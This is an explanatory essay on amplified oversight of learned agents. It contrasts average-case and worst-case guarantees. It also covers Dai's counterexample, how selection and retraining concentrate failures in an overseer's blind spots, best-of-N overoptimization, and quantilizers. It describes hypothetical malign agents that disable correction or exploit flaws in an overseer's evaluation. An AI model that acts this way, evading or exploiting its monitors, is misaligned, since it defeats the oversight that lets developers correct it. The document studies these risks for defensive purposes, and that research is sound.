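# Average-case and worst-case guarantees for amplified oversight of learned agents

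## What is an amplified overseer, and what are average-case and worst-case guarantees?

Amplified oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check on their own. The supervised system is a learned agent, meaning that its behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. The supervisor is an amplified overseer, a stronger judge that a person or program builds by calling a weaker AI model many times, each time on a part of the question. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, set out the best-known scheme, iterated amplification, in a series of blog posts and then in a 2018 paper.

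An average-case guarantee bounds the overseer's error averaged over a stated distribution of cases, while a worst-case guarantee holds for every member of a stated set. Most of what researchers can prove or measure in machine learning is average-case, but some of the failures people fear from very capable agents would only have to happen once to do serious harm. In a 2018 online discussion, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI alignment, asked Christiano whether an overseer that does well on average would find what is wrong with the particular agent it is examining.

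### Why people need help to judge

Training an agent requires a way to score what it does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that score can come from. A program can compute the score for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling a photograph or driving a car. For tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, one person can neither do the job nor take in enough of it to tell whether an agent did it well.

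Waiting to see how things turn out is possible in principle, but a design for a city's transit system yields a data point only after about ten years. Training on a proxy that is easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, is faster, but an agent trained hard on that proxy may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

An output can be hard to judge because of its length or because of the reasoning behind it. A contract of several thousand pages is too long for a reader to check, though a lawyer could judge any one clause in it. A strong Go program's move fits on one board, but an expert may still have no idea whether it is good, because the reasons for it lie in calculations that the expert cannot follow.

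### One cycle of iterated amplification

A person who cannot judge the whole alone may be able to judge it with help. Amplification therefore gives a person, H, many copies of the current model, A. H splits the question into subquestions, puts each one to a copy of A, and uses the replies to settle on an answer. The combination of H and the copies is called Amplify(A). It is slower than A, but better as long as the extra calls help at all, and Christiano and colleagues point out that even a 10% improvement gives a useful training signal. In the next step, distillation, a new and faster model learns to reproduce Amplify(A)'s answers, or to act in ways that Amplify(A) approves of. This model is the distilled agent, Distill(Amplify(A)). It replaces A, and the cycle repeats.

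One of the paper's toy tasks shows how this gets started. A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 64 sends each number to one of those numbers, with no two landing on the same one. The task is to find σᵏ(x), the number reached from x after applying σ k times, for k up to 63. The overseer can look up a single application of σ. It also knows how to halve the problem, for example by splitting six applications into three followed by three more.

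1. At the start A is untrained and answers at random, so its help is worthless. The overseer can still find σ²(x) and σ³(x) with lookups alone. A trains on these answers until it gives them in one step.
2. Now somebody asks for σ⁶(5). The overseer asks A for σ³(5), and suppose the reply is 17. It asks A for σ³(17), gets 42, and answers 42. For σ⁷(5) it looks up one more step from 42. Amplify(A) now handles powers up to 7, which A could not, and the next A trains on those.
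3. The reach roughly doubles with each round: up to 15, then 31, then 63.

In the experiment, these steps ran in parallel rather than in separate rounds, and a hand-coded procedure replaced the person. A second model learned to imitate that procedure, so the permutation task needed only about 7,000 calls to the procedure itself. Ordinary supervised training on similar tasks took tens of millions of correct answers. Across five tasks, amplification learned almost as fast as training on the true answers, with about twice the computation per question. The result is good evidence that the loop can be stable, but a program could check the answers to all five tasks, so the experiment did not test whether people can split up a real problem like the transit design.

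Christiano and colleagues treat the overseer's decomposition of a task as a training aid that the distilled agent does not keep. The agent may solve the task in a completely different way, using heuristics that consider the whole problem at once. This is much of the reason it is fast, but it also means that nobody can vouch for the agent by pointing to the overseer's careful steps.

The overseer is supposed to keep the new agent from misbehaving by remaining more capable than it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Alex Zhu wrote in 2018 and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, says that in each cycle the distilled agent is stronger than A but much weaker than Amplify(A). Because a thorough evaluation takes a lot of resources, the overseer carries one out only occasionally, at random, and penalises the agent severely if it finds subversion. Zhu compares this to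 tax audits with penalties so severe that no one would be tempted to cheat, even with a 99% chance of getting away with it. The comparison assumes that an audit would detect the fraud.

Zhu also points out that distillation involves more than imitation, contrary to a common misreading. Imitation gets the new agent started, but most of the assurance is meant to come from reinforcement learning, in which the overseer helps set the reward, and from red teams that look for situations in which the agent would turn against its overseer.

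The same scheme appears under other names. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, abbreviated it as IDA and noted its similarity to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that improved by training on the results of its own search. Hubinger (2020) writes the amplified model as Amp(M) in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* and lists the scheme among the major contenders, alongside debate and recursive reward modelling.

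"Amplified oversight" has since become the broader term. Google DeepMind uses it for any method that aims at feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. Its standard example is debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. Amplified oversight in this sense aims for a correct verdict on one input and the output it produced. A worst-case guarantee is meant to also cover how the agent behaves on inputs that nobody has shown to the overseer. Even a perfect grader of the outputs it sees would leave that problem open, and Google DeepMind treats it separately, under robust training.

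### What an average is taken over

Let L(A, x) be the error of agent A on case x, from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for a complete failure. An average-case guarantee bounds the mean error over a distribution D: E[L(A, x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D. A worst-case guarantee bounds the error on each case in a set S: L(A, x) ≤ ε for every x in S.

An agent that always fails on one question out of 10,000 and gets the rest right has a worst-case error of 100%. Its mean error is 0.01% if all the questions are equally likely, but 50% if users ask the question it fails on half the time. The weights used to compute the mean are called the averaging distribution, and somebody has to choose them. In the permutation experiment, a third of the test examples came from the largest problems, a third from the smallest and the rest from sizes in between. The researchers chose this mix because it gave a useful picture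 of progress.

Claims about overseers are harder to read than claims about question-answerers, since there are several things one might be averaging over and people often leave out which:

- Tasks. The overseer or the agent gets a random job from some range of jobs. "It usually answers well" is a claim of this type.
- Inputs to one agent. The agent stays the same and the situations it meets vary. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano went on to found, wants to estimate how often a given model will cause a catastrophe, and that frequency is an average over inputs.
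- Agents. The input or the test may stay the same while the agent varies, for example across training runs with different random starts. ARC's research includes this kind too, where it compares its estimators with sampling over random instances of an architecture.
- The overseer's own randomness. Agent and test both stay fixed, and the overseer, which makes random choices as it works, gives different verdicts on different runs.

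The miss rate m(b) measures only the last of these. For a fixed agent b that has a failure, m(b) is the probability that the overseer fails to report it. If b has no failure, m(b) is zero by definition. An m(b) of 0.1 means that the overseer misses b's failure in one run in ten on average. The miss rate doesn't count false alarms, so an overseer that reported a failure in every agent would have a miss rate of zero for all of them but be useless. A low miss rate is therefore informative only alongside a limit on how often the overseer reports failures in agents that have none.

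When a developer reports that an overseer caught 90% of faulty agents, the figure is an average of 1 − m(b) over some collection of agents, not the value of m(b) for the agent about to be deployed. Dai's counterexample to Christiano depends on that difference.

### Malign failures and the two guarantees

Christiano asks for a worst-case guarantee only against malign failures, in which the agent uses its abilities against the overseer's wishes. An agent fails malignly if, for example, it works out how to disable the process that would have corrected it, and such failures get worse as the agent becomes more able. The guarantee does not need to cover honest mistakes, such as underestimating the cost of a tunnel.

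Christiano concedes that the line between the two can blur. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches through all possible strategies for the one that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search will optimize fully for something the person does not want, and a mistake about preferences ends up looking like opposition. Christiano hopes to draw a sharper line by training agents to be corrigible, which roughly means that they help people stay in control and correct the agents, instead of training them to pursue a finished account of what people want.

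This leads to two requirements, which Christiano proposed in 2018. The performance guarantee is that the system does its tasks well on average, and the control guarantee is that it never acts malignly on any input.

Christiano hopes to get the stronger, worst-case guarantee for the more serious failures, the actions that would wreck the training process. He does not expect any learner to match a complicated target on every possible input, but he thinks avoiding these actions is an easier property that many different models could have. An agent can leave a wide margin around such actions and still do its job. This hope rests on the empirical assumptions that keeping the margin does little to hinder the agent's work and that training can find models that keep it.

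Driving the average failure rate down to a negligible level is a sensible plan in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do serious harm, because developers can correct the agent's mistakes and retrain it. The plan breaks down once a single failure is irreversible, because retraining can't undo the harm. If each decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure over a million decisions is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Independence is also a generous assumption, since a flaw in the agent's picture of the world can make many decisions go wrong together, possibly under conditions that never came up while anyone was measuring the rate.

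Correcting the average by giving dangerous decisions more weight can make it hard to estimate. A decision that matters a billion times more than the others would need a billion times the weight, so the average would depend almost entirely on cases too rare to sample. Christiano has described the control guarantee as a way to keep these weights from becoming extremely large.

A critic in the 2018 discussion wrote the two guarantees as one formula, the average of a performance score minus the largest value that a catastrophe score takes on any input, and argued that much of what people want from an AI system does not fit it. For example, one wrong character can break a computer program but makes no difference if the program is already broken, so the value of a decision depends on other decisions. Several copies of an agent may also need to act alike, which no score for single decisions can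 express. Christiano answered partly that the overseer can take such dependencies into account when it assigns penalties, and partly that predictability is a separate goal, like being good at chess. That seems a fair reply for a proposal about malign failures, though an agent could meet both guarantees and still be poorly engineered in other ways.

### The inductive argument

Iterated amplification produces a chain of agents, each of which helps to train the next, so the hope is to prove both guarantees by induction. The base case is an agent weak enough for people to oversee directly. Zhu suggests limiting how long this agent may reflect, so that the overseer would recognise anything dangerous it could do. The inductive step is to show that if an agent A satisfies both guarantees, so does Amplify(A), and that if Amplify(A) does, so does Distill(Amplify(A)).

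For performance, the amplification step requires A to be good on average at the subquestions the overseer will ask it, so A's training distribution must include them. For control, combining well-behaved agents must not create bad behaviour that none of them has alone. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* gives the example of an operator who wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal, and another pursues views competently without knowing what they were for, even counting each view three times. A strange input, such as an oddly compelling argument, might also make the whole group behave badly. The FAQ calls it an open question how to rule out such failures.

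The distillation step trains the new agent on the overseer's answers or approval, and ordinary machine learning is enough to make it perform well on average over the training distribution. This doesn't ensure control, because training can introduce malign behaviour that was absent from Amplify(A), and the overseer has to notice it. The control guarantee for Amplify(A) covers only the overseer's own behaviour, and a well-meaning overseer can still overlook a fault in another agent. So a claim about every input to one particular agent has to rest on the overseer's performance guarantee, which holds only on average.

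## Why can an overseer that does well on average miss the failures of one agent?

Amplify(A) can meet both of Christiano's guarantees even when the agent distilled from it is malign. Dai pointed this out in a comment on Zhu's FAQ, and much of the discussion that followed was about whether it matters.

### Dai's objection

Neither guarantee ensures that Amplify(A) will notice every kind of malign behaviour that training introduces during the distillation step. An overseer that does well on average could still miss an obscure kind.

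In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu fills this gap by assuming that Amplify(A) could recognise any subversive plan, on the grounds that it has enough power to evaluate every aspect of the thinking behind the plan. But an overseer can have the resources for a thorough evaluation and still get it wrong. Zhu accepts elsewhere in the FAQ that nobody can trust an overseer with unreliable evaluations to keep the distilled agent corrigible.

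Dai proposed adding a third guarantee, which covers a class C of agents containing Distill(Amplify(A)) and the agents distilled in all later rounds. For every agent B in C, the overseer must be able to detect any violation by B of either the control guarantee or this third guarantee. B must also meet the third guarantee because B will be used to build the next overseer. If B behaves perfectly but is bad at detecting malign agents, the induction fails one round later. Dai's guarantee would repair the induction, but it is a worst-case guarantee about detection, which is a demanding requirement for a system trained to do well on average. Dai acknowledged that Christiano's way of averaging might already imply it, but thought it worth stating anyway.

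Christiano replied that the argument does not depend on the worst-case behaviour of Amplify(A). The overseer's task is roughly to find an input on which the distilled agent will behave malignly, if any exist. An overseer that performs well on average will find such an input with reasonably high probability, and the developers can then act on it. Christiano added some qualifications:

- Asking the question in those literal words won't work, and finding a version that does is an important research goal.
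- The argument needs facts about the problem as well as facts about the overseer.
- Dai's concern might apply to a different proposal, in which amplification supplies the specifications for formally verifying each new model.

If Amplify(A) can't do the task at all, Christiano thought, the whole approach fails anyway.

Dai answered with a counterexample. "High probability" refers to an agent drawn at random from the distribution that the guarantee covers. Suppose that distribution contains 1,000 equally likely agents, all of them malign, and the overseer finds the bad input for all but one. Its average miss rate is 0.1%. If the agent it misses is Distill(Amplify(A)), then m(b) is 1 for the only agent that will be used. The overseer has then met its performance guarantee even though the agent it trained violates the control guarantee.

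Christiano then argued that the distribution can be chosen to give the current agent heavy weight, and that the overseer can test that agent repeatedly. The counterexample is still valid, though, for an average spread across many agents.

### When failures are rare

Christiano's task includes the condition "if any exist", and for a benign agent the correct answer is that none do. This makes it easy to score well on average when most agents are benign. Suppose 100 agents out of 10,000 are malign, and an overseer calls every agent benign without looking at it. Its average error is only 1%, but it misses every malign agent.

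An overseer that catches most malign agents can have a worse average than one that never looks. Suppose it catches 90 of the 100 malign agents but raises a false alarm on 5% of the benign ones. It makes 10 + 495 = 505 errors, or about 5%, which is five times as many as the overseer that never looks. Yet it is far more useful, because only 10 of the 9,415 agents it approves are malign, about one in 940 instead of one in 100. Its average is worse because the average error counts a false alarm and a missed malign agent as equally bad, and the 495 false alarms outnumber the 90 malign agents it catches.

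A tighter bound on average error helps only if it is below the share of malign agents. If 1% of agents are malign, a bound of 0.1% means that the overseer misses at most a tenth of them. If one agent in a million is malign, an overseer that approves every agent without checking has an average error of 0.0001%, a thousandth of the same bound. So as developers get better at avoiding malign agents, a fixed bound on average error implies less about the overseer's ability to find them.

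Averaging over malign agents alone would expose the idle overseer, whose average miss rate would be 100%. But developers would need malign agents to test the overseer on, and the average could still mislead them. An average miss rate of 10% might mean that the overseer misses each malign agent one time in ten, or that it always catches nine-tenths of them and never catches the rest. In the second case, the overseer has a blind spot, a kind of failure that it misses every time. In Dai's counterexample, the overseer's blind spot is a single agent.

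### Approved agents are not a random sample

Developers keep the agents that the overseer approves of and discard or retrain the others, so the overseer's mistakes help to determine which agent they end up with. This makes the one agent that the overseer misses more likely to be the one in use than if training drew an agent at random from the 1,000, in which case the chance would be one in 1,000.

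Suppose again that there are 10,000 agents, 100 of them malign. Of the malign agents, 90 have a familiar kind of failure that the overseer catches 99% of the time, and the other 10 have an obscure kind that it never catches. The overseer raises no false alarms.

| Kind of agent | Before the check | Approved (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Familiar failure | 90 | 0.9 |
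| Obscure failure | 10 | 10 |

The check is worth doing because it cuts the share of malign agents from 1% to 0.11%, but it also changes which failures remain. Obscure failures made up 10% of all failures before the check and make up 92% after it. The overseer caught 89% of the malign agents the first time. If the developers repeat the check on the agents it approved, the overseer will catch about 8% of the remaining malign ones. The 89% average was accurate for the original population, but the developers are choosing from the approved agents.

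Retraining the agents that fail the check can increase the number of obscure failures, whereas discarding them leaves it unchanged. Suppose each round of retraining removes a familiar failure 45% of the time, turns it into one the overseer can't see 5% of the time, and otherwise changes nothing. If the developers retrain each agent until the overseer approves it, one in ten ends up with a hidden failure. About 9 of the 90 retrained agents then join the 10 that the overseer missed from the start, which raises the number of undetected failures from 10 to about 19.

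Christiano gave a similar warning in 2018 about transparency techniques, which examine a model's internal reasoning. These techniques may at first reveal how a model would fail, but after many generations of selection, developers might have removed only the failures they could understand. Christiano advised anyone who is unsure of their methods and sees one potential catastrophic failure to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of just training the failure away.

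Picking the best-rated of several candidates can be worse still, because it can favour agents that exploit the overseer's mistakes. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the overseer's scoring and is rated above every sound candidate. A developer who takes a single candidate has a 0.1% chance of getting one of these. Although the overseer's average accuracy stays the same, choosing the best-rated of 100 candidates raises the chance to 9.5%, the best of 1,000 to 63%, and the best of 5,000 to 99.3%.

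An agent can get past the overseer without planning to. In a later discussion with Hubinger, Dai described an agent whose thoughts are about some unrelated topic but happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. The agent has these thoughts because training rewarded them, so an overseer that searches its reasoning for hostile plans will not find any. Zhu's severe penalties would not deter such an agent either, since it isn't deciding whether to cheat. Dai expected that training hard enough for the overseer's approval would reliably trigger such problems, including bugs in the overseer's code and inputs too different from those it can handle.

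### How much selection can cost

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large the damage can be when the scorer is accurate on average. In the paper, a language model produces candidate answers to a prompt, and a learned scorer, called a reward model, rates them. The same reasoning should apply to an overseer that rates candidate agents, because the mathematics uses only the candidates' probabilities and scores.

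Let π(y) be the probability that the language model produces candidate y, r(y) the true quality of y, and s(y) the score that the reward model gives it. The average-case guarantee is a bound on the mean squared error over the language model's own candidates:

ε² = E[(s(y) − r(y))²], for y drawn from π.

The most common selection method, best-of-N, draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Huang and colleagues measured its shortfall, which is how far its expected true quality falls below that of some better way of answering. They proved that for any average error ε up to 1/4 and any N that is not too small, the shortfall can be at least about √(Nε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a fixed average error, the possible shortfall therefore grows with the number of candidates.

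A simple arrangement gives the same square root:

1. Put all of the reward model's error on a rare group of candidates with total probability 1/N, and let it overrate each of them by Δ.
2. The mean squared error is then Δ²/N, so Δ = √(Nε²).
3. Among N draws, at least one comes from the rare group about 63% of the time.
4. If the overrating is just enough to put that candidate on top, best-of-N returns it.

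For example, let N be 100, let ordinary candidates have a true quality of 0.5, and let the rare ones be worthless but score just over 0.5. The reward model's scores are off by only 0.005 on average, but best-of-100 returns a worthless candidate 63% of the time, which lowers expected quality by about 0.32.

A better selection method can reduce the loss, but only down to a limit that depends on coverage. Coverage measures how much more often the better way of answering, π*, gives its typical answers than the language model, π, does. It is the expected value of π*(y)/π(y) for y drawn from π*. If π* chooses only from the best 1% of the model's candidates, in the same proportions as the model, coverage is 100. Huang and colleagues proved that for any selection method, and any coverage C of at least 16 that the model allows, some arrangement of true quality and scores leaves a shortfall of at least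 ¼√(Cε²). With C = 100 and ε² = 0.0025, as in the example, the shortfall is at least 0.125.

Like Dai's counterexample, these results show that bad cases exist, but not that the errors of real reward models fall in the worst places. However, they don't depend on the coincidence in Dai's example, where the overseer's one mistake happens to fall on the chosen agent. If rare, bad candidates get high scores, choosing by score is enough to find them. Earlier work suggests that the problem is widespread. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that, across a wide range of environments and pairs of objectives, optimizing a proxy had a high probability of first improving the true objective and then making it worse.

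Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-N's shortfall shrinks as the reward model improves, provided that N is large enough to include good candidates and small enough to leave out most of the overrated ones. The right N depends on quantities that a developer may not know, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. Their result is stronger when π* never favours any single answer by more than a fixed factor. In that case, best-of-N with a well-chosen N does about as well as the general limit allows.

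Their own method, which they call InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can do for a candidate. It returns y with probability close to

π(y) · max(0, (s(y) − λ)/β).

Here β sets the degree of caution, and λ is chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. A candidate's probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds λ, so a rare candidate that scores slightly higher than the others is still rarely chosen. In the example with worthless candidates, all the scores are nearly equal, so the rare group keeps a probability of about 1% and the loss stays near 0.005 instead of 0.32. With β set well, the method matches the general limit up to a constant factor, and its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. In tests on grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the cautious method did not show this decline.

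A similar result exists for training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proves that a cautious training objective limits the damage from the reward model's errors, as long as the preference data partly cover the behaviour the developers want.

Caution also holds back candidates that deserve their high scores. When Hubinger and Dai discussed an earlier idea of this kind, the quantilizer, Dai worried that such an agent would no longer find the best plans and would lose out to less cautious competitors. The guarantees also still hold only on average. An expected shortfall of 0.01 could mean that every answer is slightly worse than it should be or that one in 100 is a complete failure, and the difference matters a great deal if the failure is malign.

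### Does gradient descent look for blind spots?

Best-of-N compares finished candidates and picks the top one, whereas gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, makes many small changes to a single model based on what the model currently does. If the model never does anything that touches one of the overseer's blind spots, it gets no reward there, and training doesn't directly push it towards the blind spot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Christiano's plan, was willing to treat gradient descent as neutral in that it has no aims of its own. He was concerned about the irregular behaviour it leaves in a model, and about later rounds in which a powerful AI system takes over part of the training.

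Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give this counter-view a mathematical basis. They studied policy gradient, the form of gradient-based training used in most reinforcement learning of language models. In the simplest version of their setting, the outputs have nothing in common with one another, and the push on output y is

(current probability of y) × (reward for y − average reward).

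The reward for an output with a probability of one in a million therefore has only a millionth of the effect on training that it would otherwise have.

They then compared two copies of a model, one trained on the true rewards and the other on rewards that are wrong for some set of outputs. The copies stay close together throughout training if the model is very unlikely to produce those outputs at the start. More exactly, no event's probability differs between them by more than δ up to training time T if the wrongly rewarded outputs have a total initial probability of at most

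2δ / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is now the largest reward error and B is the length of the longest vector that describes an output.

The condition quickly becomes stricter as T grows. With Δ and B equal to 1 and δ equal to 0.01, the initial probability has to be below about one in a million for T = 1, and below about four in 100 billion for T = 2. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so training may be safer than it implies. The proof also assumes a simple kind of model, a single input and exact gradients. It gives good reason to think that short training will not lead the agent to a blind spot with a very low initial probability, but it offers little reassurance about long training.

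An overseer's errors can also come in degrees. Suppose it slightly overrates confident answers and greatly overrates extremely confident ones. The model already gives some mildly overconfident answers, so the errors are not confined to improbable outputs and the result does not apply. In the version where outputs share features, rewarding one output also raises the probability of similar ones. Rewarding mildly overconfident answers could therefore lead the model towards extreme overconfidence before it has ever received a reward for an extremely confident answer.

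Shang and colleagues also found that an error's effect depends on which output is misjudged and what reward it gets. Average error doesn't capture these differences. Giving a bad output the highest reward can lead training straight to it. Giving it a middling reward can stall training there for a long time if the model starts out more likely to produce it than the best output. Underrating a mediocre output can even help, by keeping the model from settling on it and speeding up its progress towards a better one.

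They trained four small language models against 13 reward models, using a separate reward model to stand in for the truth. They then compared each reward model's ranking accuracy, which is how often it puts the better output first, with the true improvement after training. The correlation was below 0.4 and in some settings negative. A measure that ignored the misrankings least likely to do harm usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlation with the improvement also stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help, so errors on rare outputs were probably not the main reason for the weak correlation.

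One possible reason is that an overseer may be tested on different outputs from the ones it oversees. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually test reward models on a varied collection of outputs, but in training a reward model rates only what the current model produces. If the two sets of outputs differ substantially, the benchmark accuracy may be misleading. Average scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicted how well a reward model would do at best-of-N selection, but results in RLHF also depended on whether the reward model and the trained model came from the same lineage. Average accuracy is therefore a useful guide to typical quality under best-of-N and a weaker one under training. These experiments measured ordinary quality, so they provide little evidence about rare malign failures.

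Hubinger was hopeful for a different reason. Training is slow and continuous, so there should always be an earlier model whose amplified version can oversee the current one. If a way of fooling the overseer takes several steps to develop, the overseer can inspect the sequence of models, and developers can retrain from just before it began to develop. Hubinger acknowledged that this fails if training can easily reach a strategy that the overseer firmly approves of without passing through anything that looks unacceptable. A blind spot that training can approach gradually would make this possible.

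Dai doubted that training would stay slow and continuous. People can optimize in leaps, so other algorithms presumably can too, and a future training method might predict where gradient descent is heading and jump there directly. Dai also worried about the early rounds, when the model and its overseer are both weak and even a moderately clever training process could outdo them. Hubinger answered that people would do most of the work in those rounds, and that they would need interpretability tools good enough to understand simple models without an AI system's help.

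## How does the averaging distribution limit what can be concluded about one agent?

In Dai's counterexample, the overseer always misses one agent, but that agent is one of 1,000, so the failure adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average failure rate. In an average over two agents, the same failure would add 50 points. An overseer can therefore have a good average and still do badly on an agent that has little weight in the averaging distribution.

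### From an average to one agent

Let D(b) be the weight that the averaging distribution D gives to agent b, with all the weights adding up to one. The average miss rate is the sum of D(b) · m(b) over all agents. Suppose this sum is at most ε. Weights and miss rates are never negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum:

D(b) · m(b) ≤ ε, and therefore m(b) ≤ ε / D(b).

If the average miss rate is 2%, an agent with a weight of 0.5 has a miss rate of at most 4%, and an agent with a weight of 0.1 has one of at most 20%. For a weight of 0.001, the formula gives a bound of 2,000%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. The average constrains an agent's miss rate only if the agent's weight is larger than the average miss rate. In Dai's example both are 0.1%, so the bound is exactly 100%.

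The average alone doesn't support a stronger conclusion about b. An overseer could catch every failure in the other agents, miss b's failure at a rate of ε/D(b) (or every time if that ratio is above one), and still have an average within ε. A better bound for b requires further information, such as how the overseer works or how closely b resembles agents that it handled well.

An average miss rate of 2% can also bound the individual miss rates of at most 49 agents, whatever distribution the developers choose. The average rules out a 100% miss rate for an agent only if that agent's weight is above 2%. Because the weights add up to one, at most 49 agents can have a weight that large.

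The average is more useful for describing the population as a whole. Agents with a miss rate of at least t have a total weight of at most ε/t. If the average is 2%, the agents that the overseer misses at least half the time make up no more than 4% of the population, though the average doesn't identify them. If developers draw an agent at random from D, with no further selection, the chance that it has a failure the overseer misses is at most 2%.

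The 4% for an agent with a weight of 0.5 is a miss rate, not the chance that an approved agent has a failure. That chance also depends on how likely a failure was before the check.

### Groups of agents and changes of distribution

The same reasoning works for a group G with total weight D(G). Misses within the group can't add more than ε to the overall average, so the group's average miss rate is at most ε/D(G). If agents from one training method make up 10% of the population and the overall average is 2%, the overseer misses at most 20% of the failures in that group, averaged over its members. This bound can be informative even when each member's weight is too small to give a useful bound for that agent alone, as with 100 agents that each have a weight of 0.001. But the overseer could still miss every failure by 20 of those 100 agents.

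*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor gives each patient a range, and the range contains the true result for 95% of patients. If patients under 25 make up 5% or less of the total, the range could be wrong for all of them. If they make up 10%, it must be right for at least half of them.

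A similar bound applies when developers measure the average over D but will take their agents from another distribution, Q. Let w be the largest value of Q(b)/D(b) for any agent. Then

Σ Q(b) · m(b) = Σ (Q(b)/D(b)) · D(b) · m(b) ≤ w · Σ D(b) · m(b) ≤ wε.

If no agent is more than w times as likely under a distribution Q as under the averaging distribution D, the average miss rate under Q is at most w times the average under D. With w = 5, for example, an average miss rate of 2% can rise to at most 10%. The bound for a single agent b is the case where Q puts all its weight on b, so w = 1/D(b). For a group G, Q is D restricted to the group's members, and w = 1/D(G).

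In *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018) use this inequality to study learners that train on one population and are then used on another. One example is a health predictor trained on people from American universities, who tend to be younger and have better health care than the general population. They prove that a learner can make up for the difference by aiming for a smaller training error, and that the number of extra examples it needs grows only polynomially with w. This is practical if w is 5, but if w is a million, an overseer needs an average miss rate of 0.00001% under D to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% under Q.

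The inequality also assumes that each miss rate m(b) stays the same when the distribution changes. If developers retrain the overseer in the meantime, the old miss rates may no longer apply, however similar the two populations are.

Developers can keep w small by limiting how hard they select, as in the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor designed as a safer alternative to an agent that maximizes a score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the options in a trusted distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so w is at most 1/q.

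Suppose developers pick an agent at random from the top-rated 10% of a population with an average miss rate of 2%. This makes any given agent at most 10 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw from the whole population, so the chosen agent's expected miss rate in a fresh check is at most 20%. If they instead take the best-rated of 1,000 candidates, a rare agent can become almost 1,000 times as likely to be chosen, and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%.

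*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this limit is tight. Suppose a score leaves out part of the objective, this hidden part can only make things worse, and human demonstrations cause little hidden harm on average. A quantilizer's expected hidden harm is then at most 1/q times that of the demonstrations. No other strategy with the same maximum ratio between its action probabilities and the demonstrations' has a better guarantee, because all the hidden harm might come from the action whose probability rose by the largest factor.

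Carey also tested the method in three simulated control tasks and games. Reinforcement learners that maximized the given score did poorly on the true objective in all three, and the quantilizers did better. However, the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in only one task, and only at the strictest setting, q = 0.01.

### When the average leaves the agent out

If D(b) is zero, there is no bound, because the overseer could miss b every time without changing the average. Similarly, in Carey's analysis, if a strategy ever takes an action that the demonstrations never include, its possible hidden harm has no limit.

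A gap in coverage is less serious when developers will use many agents. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) assumes that the new population lies mostly, but not entirely, within the old one. Suppose a share η of Q consists of agents with no weight in D. At worst the overseer misses all of these, so the average miss rate under Q is at most wε + η, where w is now computed only over the agents that D includes. If η is 1%, the gap adds at most one percentage point. But if Q is a single agent, η is either 0 or 1, and if it is 1, we can conclude nothing about that agent from the average.

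Any natural distribution over large neural networks gives each exact network practically no weight. Such a network has billions of adjustable numbers, and two training runs with different random starts will almost never produce exactly the same ones. Carey notes the same difficulty for continuous actions, where each action has probability zero, so any method that chooses a single best action loses the guarantee.

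To conclude anything about a new network, developers have to place it in a group that has weight in the averaging distribution and assume that the overseer does about as well on that network as on the rest of the group. The conclusion is justified only if that assumption is true.

### Giving the current agent half the weight

Christiano avoided the problem by choosing a different distribution. About half of the overseer's tasks are to "try to verify that the current agent is benign", and the rest are needed only because A also has to learn to evaluate actions. The plan does not average over any other distribution of distilled agents, such as the population of 1,000 in Dai's counterexample.

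Here D(b) is 0.5, so an average error of 2% implies that the overseer misses a failure in the current agent at most 4% of the time. Dai's overseer, which always misses failures in the current agent, would have an average error of at least 50% and could not meet the performance guarantee. The guarantee for the other tasks weakens only a little, because halving their weight at most doubles the bound on their error.

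This answers the counterexample as Dai first stated it, but the 4% figure applies to one fixed agent. During training, that half of the distribution is shared among many successive versions of the agent. It also leaves open how anyone would know that ε is 2%. Measuring the overseer's error on the current agent would require knowing whether the agent is malign, which is what developers are trying to find out.

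Christiano relies on an argument about learning instead:

1. Suppose that training can find some model that does well on most of the subquestions that come up in verifying the current agent.
2. Training will then make A do well on most of them too.
3. If amplification preserves average performance, Amplify(A) will do well at verifying the current agent.

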